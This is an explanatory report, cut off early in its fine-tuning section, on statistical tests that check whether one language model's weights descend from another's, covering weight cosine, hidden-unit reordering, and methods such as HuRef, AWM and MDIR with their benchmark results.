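# Tracing an AI model's origin from its weights: which ways of deriving a model preserve the evidence

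## What it means for one model's weights to come from another's

Developers usually make a large AI model by changing one that someone has already trained, then release the result under a new name. The new model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model computes with, then come from the old model's weights. A publisher may name the old model, omit it or name the wrong one, but the two sets of weights often stay similar enough that anyone who has both can check whether the models are related.

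### Weights, layers and checkpoints

A neural network repeatedly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion weights in 32 layers, which run one after another. For each word or piece of a word in the text, the model carries a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this list the residual stream. All 32 layers share it, so each number has to keep its place in the list throughout the model. Each layer also has 11,008 intermediate values of its own, called hidden units, which no other layer uses directly.

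Training normally begins with a random initialisation, in which a program fills the weight matrices with random numbers centred on zero. The program then runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and moves every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and a released model is a published checkpoint.

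Instead of starting from random weights, the training program can load an existing checkpoint and continue from there. Most ways of deriving one model from another are variations on this step.

| Process | What the developer does | What passes from the earlier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on a fairly small set of examples, chosen for a task or a style of answering | All the weights, as a starting point |
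| Continued pretraining | Continues training on a large body of text, sometimes hundreds of billions of words | All the weights, as a starting point |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | Freezes the weights and trains a small add-on: pairs of thin matrices, whose products get added to the frozen matrices | All the weights, plus a correction |
| Quantisation | Rounds each weight so that it takes up, say, 4 bits instead of 16 | All the weights, with rounding error |
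| Merging | Combines the weights of several models position by position, often as a weighted average | A share from each parent |
| Pruning | Deletes layers, hidden units or single weights, then usually trains the rest to recover lost quality | The weights that remain |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" | Nothing, if the student has a fresh random initialisation |

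The earlier model is the base model, and a model that inherited weights from it, directly or through others, is a descendant. A suspect model is one whose origin is in question. A model can be derived in several steps. For example, someone fine-tunes a base model, someone else merges the result with another fine-tune, and a third person quantises the merge. In this report, a weight chain is an unbroken series of models in which each began from the weights of the one before, since there is no settled name for such a series.

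### Inheriting weights and imitating behaviour

Distillation, in the last row of the table, is the exception, because a student can answer much as its teacher does without sharing any of its weights. The annotator guidelines in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, therefore count a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, not just its architecture or code.

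*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea statistically. It treats only the initial weights as random, and the rest of training (the data, its order, the settings) as a fixed procedure that turns initial weights into final ones. Two models are independent if their random initialisations were independent, even if their developers used the same data or trained one on the other's outputs.

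Drawing the line here matches what tests on the weights can detect. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same 7-billion-weight architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the data. They compared the pair at four points in training, using four tests of relatedness. The lowest of the sixteen scores was 0.027, which is consistent with chance, since about one independent pair in twenty should score below 0.05. The training runs were short, at most 18 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but fully trained models with separate initialisations also tested as independent.

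Behaviour is a much worse guide to a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far various models' next-word predictions diverged from those of Llama 2 7B. The original LLaMA 7B, which Meta trained separately, was closer to Llama 2 than any of the four descendants they tested. Code Llama, which started from Llama 2's weights, was further away than two of the independent models. Fine-tuning changes a model's outputs much more readily than it changes the bulk of its weights.

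A model can get its weights from one company's model and be trained on the outputs of another's. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training weights from Alibaba's Qwen family on outputs of its own model R1. NVIDIA then trained that model further and released the result as AceReason-Nemotron-7B. Its weights therefore descend from Qwen rather than R1, and *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the models with Qwen weights.

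The same distinction applies to a current commercial dispute. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes American firms that accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, while prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. A student trained from a fresh initialisation would contain none of the American weights, whereas a product built on an open model's checkpoint contains that model's weights.

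The networking company Cisco defines provenance differently from Zhu and colleagues. Its Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules published in 2026 for deciding when two models are related, counts distillation as a form of descent, so a freshly initialised student is related to its teacher even though the two are independent under the statistical definition. But Cisco treats two separate training runs as unrelated even if they used the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its random draws). If the seed gave both runs identical initial weights, the resulting models are not independent in the statistical sense, although neither was derived from the other. Cisco's rule on distillation may well suit a licence that forbids training on a model's outputs, but it cannot be applied by looking at weights. Anyone who reads that two models "share provenance" therefore needs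 to know which definition the writer used.

### Why independent weights are nearly at right angles

To compare two models of the same shape, write out each one's weights as a single long list, a vector, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For weights *a* and *b* this weight cosine is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Identical models have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

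Suppose *a* and *b* are two independent random initialisations. Each product *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the products mostly cancel. Their sum typically grows only as √*n*, while the product of the two lengths grows as *n*, so the cosine is typically about 1/√*n* in size. With two weights it could be almost anywhere between −1 and 1. With a million its size is around 0.001, and with 7 billion around 0.00001.

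(A few weights break the assumption. The scaling factors that keep the residual stream at a steady size usually start at 1 in every model, so they look alike even in unrelated models. The argument applies to the large matrices, which hold nearly all the weights.)

A descendant begins training as an exact copy of the base, so the cosine between their weights is 1. Training then adds an update, which is the difference between the descendant's weights and the base's. If the update is *r* times as long as the base's weight vector and at right angles to it, the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + *r*²). An update one-tenth as long as the base's vector gives a cosine of 0.995, and one of equal length gives 0.71. The update would have to be a hundred times as long as the base's vector to bring the cosine down to 0.01.

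Measured values are consistent with this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool that compares samples of weights, reports a cosine of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of it. By the formula above, that corresponds to an update about 2% as long as the base. The cosine between a copy of Mistral 7B and an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003. Heavier changes narrow the gap, and some kinds of change make the plain cosine useless, but an ordinary fine-tune whose maker has hidden nothing is hard to confuse with an unrelated model.

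### Reordering hidden units

One thing can wreck the cosine without changing the model's behaviour at all. Take a tiny network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output adds up the hidden units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. For the input (1, 2):

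| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Value | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| B | −1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2, 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The output is 17. If we store the units in the order C, A, B instead, moving each unit's outgoing weight along with its incoming ones, the output is −2 + 15 + 4, which is still 17. The two versions agree on every input because the order of a sum does not matter. But the stored list of weights changes from (1, 2, −1, 1, 2, 0, 3, 4, −1) to (2, 0, 1, 2, −1, 1, −1, 3, 4), and the cosine similarity between those lists is 6/37, or about 0.16.

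The layers of a real language model have the same property. In the design that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the part of a layer that contains the hidden units computes *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*). Here *x* comes from the residual stream, *G*, *U* and *D* are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function applied to each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit corresponds to one row of *G*, one row of *U* and one column of *D*. Reordering the rows of *G*, the rows of *U* and the columns of *D* in the same way leaves the result unchanged for every *x*. Three hidden units can be ordered in six ways, while the 11,008 in a layer of Llama 2 7B can be ordered in 11,008 factorial ways. Each layer's hidden units can be reordered without adjusting the other layers. The residual stream can also be reordered, but only by making the same change in every layer.

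Training two independent models on the same data does not make their weights similar, partly because their hidden units can be in different orders. Even if both learned to detect the same pattern, nothing would make them use the same hidden unit for it. Ordinary training changes each unit's weights but does not swap units around, so a descendant inherits the base model's unit order along with its weights.

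That inherited order is useful evidence, but it is easy to destroy. Shuffling a fine-tuned model's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged but greatly lowers its cosine with the base. A low cosine therefore cannot establish that a suspect model is independent when its maker had a reason to hide its origin. Some tests designed for that situation first try to match the two models' hidden units.

### Related, earlier, or in the wrong

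A clear relation between two models' weights does not prove that the suspect came from the base. The cosine of *a* with *b* equals the cosine of *b* with *a*, so it cannot show which model was derived from the other, and both may be fine-tunes of a third model. The relation also does not prove that anybody misbehaved, since many developers declare the models they built on. Of the 46 models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family that Chang and colleagues studied by comparing behaviour, public documentation traces 27 to Qwen weights and nine to Meta's Llama weights. Whether a derivation was improper depends on the licence and on what the publisher said about it, and neither is in the weights.

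A licensor wants to know whether someone else's product contains its model and whether that product complies with the licence. Even permissive licences have terms, which typically require the copyright notice and licence text to be kept with the work. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that when a model came with proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications using it passed them on. An auditor, by contrast, may only need to check a publisher's claim that it trained a model from scratch.

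Security teams have another reason to trace a model's origin. If a base model has a known flaw, they want to know which deployed models descend from it through their weights, because those models may have inherited the flaw. Chang and colleagues point out that descent does not prove a model has the flaw, so someone still has to test it.

A model's documentation often cannot settle even the first of these matters. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, naming a base model is optional and nobody verifies the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir write that over 60% of the models there document no parentage, citing work on the Model Atlas, a proposed family tree of public models. The Atlas paper, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), uses that figure for models with no documentation at all, and says separately that fewer than 30% name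 a parent. "Over 60%" is therefore true but understates the share of models that name no parent, which is more than 70%.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a newer count, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They searched several metadata fields for each of 2,556,240 models in February 2026 and found a parent for 750,495, or 29%. Some of the other 71% have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but it is unclear how many.

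The model named as a parent may also be an earlier ancestor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covered more than 800,000 models, of which about 330,000 had a model card (a model's description page) with useful information about origin. The study estimated, from 500 cards read by hand, that fewer than half of those 330,000 named the actual parent. The cards often named only the model at the root of the family, leaving out every model in between.

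The number of models to trace is growing quickly. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, found 2,942,466 public models on the site, 1,145,805 of them from 2025 alone. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of people who publish and reuse models, found that undocumented base models were among the most serious obstacles to tracing a model's origin, and that such tracing was still an aspiration for most practitioners.

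## How to test whether two sets of weights are related

There are about six serious ways to compare two checkpoints, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. A strong match is usually enough to show that the models are related, and the more laborious tests then add little. A weak match doesn't rule out a relationship, because any position-by-position comparison fails if one model's weights have been rearranged. Most of the other methods are meant for that case or for models whose shapes differ.

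All of these tests need a null distribution, which is the set of scores a test gives to pairs of independent models. Without one, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.05 is high.

### Weight cosine

Computing the weight cosine involves loading both checkpoints in the same number format, pairing their matrices by name, checking that the shapes agree, and applying the cosine formula to each pair and to all the weights together. The separate cosines help because a suspect model may have inherited only some of its matrices. The test assumes that both models have the same architecture and store their units in the same order.

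In theory, by the 1/√*n* rule, the cosine between two independent 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with entries centred on zero has a standard deviation of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. A cosine of 0.001 would be about four standard deviations from zero.

Published cosines between independent models are much larger than theory predicts. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.003 for Mistral 7B and an unrelated model. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA 7B with four separately trained models of the same size and got 0.0095 to 0.0151. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports 0.089 for Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture, and 0.158 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The last figure is about 650 theoretical standard deviations from zero, so the theory would wrongly imply that Llama 3 and Mistral share an ancestor.

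One possible reason the measured values are so high, and so different from each other, is that the mean of the scaling factors is not zero. Llama 2 7B has 65 sets of 4,096 scaling factors, and these 266,240 numbers make up 0.004% of its weights. Suppose they all stayed at their starting value of 1 in two independent models, while the other 6.7 billion weights had a typical size of 0.02. In each model, the squares of the scaling factors would add up to about 266,000 and the squares of the other weights to about 2.7 million. The scaling factors alone would then give the pair a cosine of about 0.09.

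That probably doesn't explain the 0.089, although the two values are very close. Thakur and Khoury also rearranged the hidden units of Llama 2's chat version, which leaves scaling factors (and any offset common to all the weights) untouched. The cosine with the base fell by 0.993. Since it cannot have started above 1, at most 0.007 remained, so the constant part was too small to produce 0.089. The two comparisons may have covered different weights, but Thakur and Khoury don't say which weights they counted. The other figures were calculated in different ways. The HuRef study joined all matrices and biases together, while Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses samples.

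The null therefore has to be measured, with the same code and the same choice of weights as the comparison itself. For the Llama 2 7B architecture this is feasible, and Thakur and Khoury found seven public models of that shape with separate origins. Their rule is to call a suspect related only if it scores higher against the base than every independent model does. With *n* independent models, the p-value (the probability that an independent suspect would score at least this high) is

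*p* = (1 + number of independent models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (*n* + 1).

With seven controls, *p* cannot fall below 1/8, however wide the gap between the suspect model's score and theirs. Fine-tunes of the same independent model do not count as extra controls, because their scores are not independent of each other. In practice, the evidence has to come from the size of the gap, which is very large for ordinary fine-tunes. In the HuRef comparison, ten descendants of LLaMA 7B all had cosines of at least 0.9958 with it, while the maximum for the independent models was 0.0151.

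Weight cosine is the right first test whenever the two architectures match. A value near 1 across the large matrices is hard to explain without inheritance. If the value is near zero, one of the tests below should come next.

### Shuffled copies as controls

Many architectures have few or no independent models to calibrate against. Zhu and colleagues instead make the controls from one of the two models being compared. Putting the base model's hidden units in a random order creates a copy that computes the same thing and that the developer could just as easily have ended up with.

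Two assumptions justify that last step. First, the random initialisation must make every ordering of the same starting hidden units equally likely. Second, training must give the same result whether the units are shuffled before or after it. In symbols, π(*A*(θ⁰)) = *A*(π(θ⁰)), where π is a reordering of the units, θ⁰ is the initial weights and *A* is the whole training process. The standard training algorithms meet this second condition, but an algorithm that set each unit's learning rate by its position in the list would not.

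Now suppose the suspect is independent of the base. It has no reason to resemble the base in its stored order more than it resembles any shuffled copy. If the suspect descends from the base, its units are still in the base's order, and the shuffled copies will fit much worse. The test goes as follows:

1. Compute a similarity score φ for the two models as they stand, such as the weight cosine, or the distance between the weights with a minus sign.
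2. Make *T* randomly reordered copies of the base and compute the same score for each copy against the suspect.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by *T* + 1.

The result is an exact p-value. If the suspect is independent, the original is equally likely to take any rank among the *T* + 1 scores (with ties broken at random), so with 99 shuffled copies the p-value is 0.05 or less in exactly 5% of cases. The weights don't need to have a mean of zero, because an offset common to all of them raises the scores of the shuffled copies as much as the original's. The test therefore avoids the problem that invalidates the theoretical null for weight cosine.

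The assumptions also need to hold for only one of the two models, so a developer who knows how it trained its own model can test another developer's without relying on that developer's account of its training. If the other developer has rearranged the weights, the test will probably miss a real relation, but it will not produce false alarms more often than the p-value allows.

Earlier researchers had found the raw distance between weights unreliable, because some related pairs of models were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared the same distance with those for 99 shuffled copies, and every related pair had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest that 99 copies can give. They suggest that shuffling puts the distances on a common scale.

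### Matching units row by row

A p-value of one in a million would require about a million shuffled copies, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a score whose null distribution they could work out in advance. The score uses the matrix *U* from each layer. In Llama 2 7B, *U* has 11,008 rows, one for each hidden unit.

1. Compute the cosine between every row of the base's *U* and every row of the suspect's, about 121 million cosines in all.
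2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total cosine is as large as possible. Mathematicians call this the linear assignment problem, and standard software solves it.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the stored order, using Spearman's rank correlation. If π(*i*) is the position in the suspect of the row that goes with row *i* of the base, and *h* is the number of rows, then

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

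4. Convert *r* into a p-value by computing *t* = *r*√((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)) and looking it up in Student's t-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom.

In a layer with only five units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 has only the last two units out of place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and *r* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For the pairing 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and *r* = −0.3. A random pairing of five units reaches 0.9 or more one time in 24. With 11,008 units, the standard deviation of *r* under random pairing is about 0.01, so even 0.05 would be very unlikely by chance.

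For independent models, every pairing is exactly equally likely, for the same reason that shuffled copies are as good as originals. Student's t-distribution only approximates the distribution of *r*, but the approximation is very close when there are thousands of units. The test is valid whether the rows contain weights, as here, or activations, which are the values the hidden units take when the model processes some input.

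The test gives a separate p-value for each layer of a language model. If the two models are independent, these p-values are also independent of each other, because each layer's hidden units can be reordered separately. Fisher's method can therefore combine them. It computes −2 Σ log *p*ₗ over the *L* layers and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom. Weak evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence. For example, if each of 32 layers gave a *p* of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about two in a hundred million.

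Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which belong to six families with separate initialisations. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related according to public documentation. Row matching gave each of these 69 pairs a combined p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the computer's usual format can hold. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

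The same test also works on disputed cases. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, again had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ when compared with Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same shape, had a p-value of 0.57 against Llama 2.

When the architectures match, this is the best test to run after weight cosine. It needs no outside controls, and readers can check the assumptions behind its p-value.

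### When the architectures differ

Row matching fails if the two models have different numbers of hidden units, and it misses a relation if somebody has rearranged the weights. Zhu and colleagues have a second version for these cases. It uses the fact that each hidden unit in this design computes a gate value from its input *x* and its row of *G*, and an up value from *x* and its row of *U*.

The tester runs the same text through both models and records both values for every unit. One matching pairs the units of the two models by their gate values, and another pairs them by their up values. Spearman's correlation then compares these two pairings with each other, instead of comparing one of them with the stored order:

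φ = Spearman(Match(gate values), Match(up values)).

If the suspect descends from the base, matching units by gate value and by up value should find the same partner for each unit, even if the units have been reordered. A unit's best partner by gate value doesn't predict its best partner by up value when the models are independent. Each unit's recorded values form a list with one entry per token of the text, so the tester can compare models of different widths. If one model has fewer hidden units, the tester makes up the difference with lists of zeros.

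The p-values from this version of the test have not been proven valid. Reordering a unit has to move its gate row and up row together, but Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that no other disguise could separate them. Independent training could also, in principle, make the two pairings agree slightly, for example if some units in both models tend to have large gate and up values. The experiments are reassuring, since scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while every related pair scored at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

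A harder check uses two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from separate initialisations, both with the architecture of OLMo, an open research model. The pair's lowest score, 0.027, came from the gate-and-up version of the test, which gave 0.34 or more at the other three checkpoints. Four checkpoints from a single pair are limited evidence about a test that lacks a guarantee.

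The test works on one layer at a time, so it can compare any layer of one model with any layer of the other and identify which parts the suspect model reuses. For models without gates, Zhu and colleagues trained a small gated network to imitate the corresponding part of each model, then compared the imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while three independent pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77. Each imitation takes 30,000 training steps, so this approach is worth using only when simpler methods do not apply.

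### Products that cancel the order: HuRef

Another approach is to compute something from each model's weights that doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. One example is the matrix product *W*₁*W*₂, where *W*₁ holds the weights going into a layer's hidden units and *W*₂ holds the weights coming out. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the hidden units, so reordering them doesn't change it.

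HuRef computes three such products for a layer:

*M*ₐ = *X W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *X*ᵀ,  *M*_b = *X W*_V *W*_O *X*ᵀ,  *M*_f = *X W*₁ *W*₂ *X*ᵀ.

The four matrices in the first two products belong to attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices (*W*_Q and *W*_K) determine which tokens to draw on, and the value and output matrices (*W*_V and *W*_O) determine what to take from them. *X* contains the embeddings of 4,096 tokens, which are the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent them. Multiplying by *X* on both sides sums over the residual stream as well. The result is a 4,096 by 4,096 table whose rows and columns are tokens, so each entry refers to the same two tokens in both models. The final score is the cosine between the two models' tables.

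The choice of tokens matters because a developer may have added new ones to the vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues split a large standard body of text into tokens and keep the 4,096 rarest that appear at least once. Rare tokens work well because later training changes their embeddings least.

HuRef's score has this stability, but it is noisier than the weight cosine. On the same ten descendants of LLaMA 7B, whose weight cosines were all above 0.995, HuRef's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.9995. The four independent models scored between 0.0003 and 0.03. HuRef's score probably drops more than the weight cosine because each product multiplies several matrices together, so changes to any of them accumulate.

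HuRef can also turn the products into a picture of a dog, with similar products giving similar dogs, so that a company could publish the picture without publishing its weights. For someone who has both checkpoints, the cosine between the products is more informative. It is a reasonable check when the cosine between the weights is suspiciously low, but a low HuRef score is poor evidence that the models are independent, since heavy further training can also cause one.

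### Lining up the residual streams first: AWM

Some of the same researchers later built a more robust method. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out how the two models' residual streams correspond before comparing the layers.

AWM uses the embeddings to match residual stream positions between the two models. Each column of the embedding matrix holds the values of one position for every token. AWM takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain, computes the cosine between every column of one model and every column of the other, and pairs the columns to maximize the sum of the absolute cosines. It also records the sign of each matched cosine, in case a position's sign was reversed.

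AWM then puts the base's query and key matrices into the suspect's order and compares them by centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For matrices *X* and *Y* whose columns have a mean of zero, the ordinary form is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA measures whether the rows that resemble each other in *X* are also the rows that resemble each other in *Y*. The order of the columns makes no difference to it.

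The ordinary CKA formula is seriously biased, though, and gives two independent random matrices with as many rows as columns a score of about 0.5. AWM therefore uses an unbiased variant that averages about zero for unrelated matrices. It computes this unbiased CKA for the query and key matrices of each layer, then averages the absolute values over all layers to get the final score. When the two models have different numbers of layers, AWM first pairs up the layers that are most alike.

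Zeng and colleagues measured how unrelated models score by comparing ten independent models of about 7 billion weights with one another, and did the same for ten of about 13 billion. The 45 pairs of smaller models had an average score of 0.0049 and the 45 pairs of larger ones 0.0026, with a maximum of 0.015. Sixteen descendants of Llama 2 scored at least 0.966 against their bases. The calculation takes under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card and does not require running either model. AWM is a good choice when the suspect model may have been trained much further or lost some layers, as long as the two models' vocabularies overlap.

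### Finding a rotation: MDIR

The method in Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, or MDIR for short, also begins with the embeddings of the tokens that two models have in common. Call these matrices *E* and *E′*, with one row per token. MDIR looks for the rotation (or reflection) that brings *E* as close as possible to *E′*. The answer comes from the polar decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation and a stretch. With *A* = *E′*ᵀ*E*, the rotation is

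*Ũ* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)^(−1/2).

If the suspect descends from the base and nobody has reordered its residual stream, *Ũ* should be close to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the residual stream has been reordered, *Ũ* should be close to a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. MDIR searches for the permutation *P* that fits best and computes *c* = Tr(*PŨ*ᵀ), the sum of the entries of *Ũ* where *P* has a 1. For a residual stream with *d* positions, a perfect fit gives *c* = *d*. If *Ũ* is a random rotation and *P* is fixed in advance, |*c*| is typically around 1.

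MDIR converts *c* to a p-value with the formula

*p* ≈ *d*! × exp(−*c*²/2).

The factor *d*! is the number of possible permutations, and it corrects for having picked the best one. For *d* = 4,096, this correction is so large that *c* has to exceed about 245 before *p* falls below 1. But for related models *c* often reaches 40% of its maximum, about 1,640, which gives a *p* of roughly 10^(−570,000).

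Such a number can't be taken as a literal probability, because the formula drops the correction term from a result that holds in the limit of very large *d*. The formula also assumes that independent models produce a uniformly random rotation, which Zhang and Goldstein prove only when one of the embedding matrices consists of random Gaussian numbers. Trained embeddings are not random, and two independent models may well represent common words in partly similar ways. Zhang and Goldstein argue from the dynamics of training that this should not matter much, but the p-values are less reliable than those from Zhu and colleagues' exact test.

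The control experiments are more persuasive evidence for MDIR than its formula. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models of 291 million weights, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. MDIR found a clear match between models with the same seed, even when their data differed, but no significant match between models with different seeds, even when their data were the same. The attention matrices of models trained on the same data with different seeds showed some common block patterns, which suggests that training on the same data can produce similar attention without correlated weights.

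If the embeddings match, MDIR repeats the procedure on other matrices and can identify which layers correspond. It handles models with different widths, depths and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens). It runs on modest hardware because it compares one pair of matrices at a time. It suits cases where the architecture has changed and the tester wants to know where parts of the original model ended up in the new one.

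### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury multiply the weights coming out of a layer's hidden units by the weights going in, giving *M* = *W*_out *W*_in. As with HuRef's products, the hidden units' order cancels out. The matrix *M* takes the residual stream as input and gives a change to the residual stream as output, so its rows and columns refer to the same positions. (It leaves out the nonlinear function between the two matrices, and in gated designs the gate too, so it is a summary of the weights and not the function that the layer computes.)

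Comparing these products directly would make unrelated models look related. In trained networks with a residual stream, *M* tends to contain a multiple of the identity matrix *I*, usually a negative one. Independently trained models share this feature, so it is not evidence of common descent. Thakur and Khoury tried a test based only on the strength of this identity part, and it did worse than guessing.

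They therefore subtract it. The trace tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the remainder is

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*.

Suppose, for example, that one model has *M* = (−3, 1; −1, −3), written row by row, and another has (−3, 1; 1, −3). The cosine between them is 18/20, or 0.9. Both have a trace of −6, so subtracting the identity part means adding 3 to each diagonal entry. That leaves (0, 1; −1, 0) and (0, 1; 1, 0), and the cosine between these is 0, so all of the apparent similarity came from the diagonal.

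The effect is smaller in real models but still noticeable. In language models with about 30 million weights, independent pairs had an average similarity of 0.027 before centring and 0.0015 after. According to the paper's figures, the identity part makes up roughly 2.4% of the squared length of *M* in those models. That alone would give two independent models with traces of the same sign a cosine of about 0.024, close to the 0.027 measured before centring.

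To score a pair of models, the method computes *R* for every layer, finds the best one-to-one pairing of layers, and averages the cosines between paired layers. Thakur and Khoury compared Llama 2 7B with three known descendants and with the seven independent models of the same shape. Code Llama scored lowest of the descendants, at 0.336, which is still far above every independent model. The paper's text gives scores below 0.00005 for all seven independent models, although its table lists OpenLLaMA at 0.0004.

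The signature works only when both models have the same number of layers and the same residual stream width. It is fast and doesn't require aligning hidden units. When Thakur and Khoury rearranged the weights of four public fine-tunes without changing their outputs, weight cosine fell by 0.93 to 0.99, while the signature's score changed by less than one part in ten million. The signature is a convenient next step when the models' shapes match but their weight cosine is close to zero.

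### How the methods compare

Two benchmarks allow some comparison of the methods. Shao and colleagues published LeaFBench, a collection of related and unrelated language models, in 2025, and Zhang and Goldstein ran MDIR and four other methods on it. The AWM study's own set contains 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and the 90 independent pairs used for its null distribution.

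The table gives an AUC and a detection rate for each method. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate is the share of related pairs that a method identifies when its threshold is set to wrongly flag at most 1% of independent pairs. REEF compares activations, Intrinsic Fingerprint compares the spread of the attention weights in each layer, and the gradient method uses statistics of the error signals that arise in training.

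| Method | LeaFBench: AUC | LeaFBench: detection rate | AWM's set: AUC | AWM's set: detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDIR | 1.000 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| AWM | not tested | not tested | 1.000 | 100% |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint | 0.995 | 99.2% | 0.957 | 75.0% |
| HuRef | 0.994 | 94.3% | 0.957 | 86.7% |
| REEF | 0.896 | 63.4% | 0.778 | 30.0% |
| Gradient method | 0.798 | 37.4% | not tested | not tested |
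| Weight cosine | not tested | not tested | 0.860 | 43.3% |

The three methods tested on both sets all do worse on AWM's. AWM's set is probably harder because it includes pruned models, which LeaFBench lacks, and models with trillions of tokens of further training. A 99% detection rate on one set therefore doesn't guarantee a high rate on another.

Weight cosine did surprisingly badly in AWM's set, detecting only 50% of even the ordinary fine-tunes. A 1% limit on false positives allows none among 90 independent pairs, so at least one independent pair must have scored at least as high as the half of the fine-tunes that were missed. This is hard to reconcile with the clean separation in the HuRef comparison, where all the models had the same shape, and it is another reason to calibrate on models that closely resemble the pair being tested.

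The perfect scores also deserve some caution. MDIR's and AWM's inventors ran these comparisons themselves, and neither study includes the other's method, the centred signature or Zhu and colleagues' tests. Even if the 90 pairs were independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%. The pairs come from only 20 models, so they aren't independent, and the true rate could be higher. However, MDIR's margin on LeaFBench was very wide, since any p-value threshold between 0.001 and 10^(−125,105) gave the same classifications.

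Thakur and Khoury tested their signature on much smaller networks. On 45 pairs of language models with 30 million weights, the signature and plain weight cosine both had an AUC of 1. Both also had an AUC of 1 on 52 pairs of even smaller networks, until the experimenters rearranged the weights. The AUC of weight cosine then fell to between 0.80 and 0.86 whenever the units' order had changed. The signature stayed at 1, and so did an older method that realigns the hidden units before comparing them. On the language models, the older method took 388 milliseconds per pair and the signature took 5, a difference that matters little unless someone is screening thousands of models.

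## Fine-tuning, continued pretraining and LoRA

An ordinary fine-tune changes its base's weights so little that almost any of these tests will show the relation. After continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, some tests still give overwhelming evidence, but others lose the signal. LoRA leaves an especially clear trace if the tester has the exact base model to compare with.

### How far training moves the weights

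The weight cosine after an update is 1/√(1 + *r*²) if the update *u* is at right angles to the base's weight vector *w* and *r* times as long. By the Pythagorean theorem, the descendant's vector *w* + *u* then has length ‖*w*‖√(1 + *r*²). The dot product of *w* and *w* + *u* is ‖*w*‖², and dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors gives the formula.

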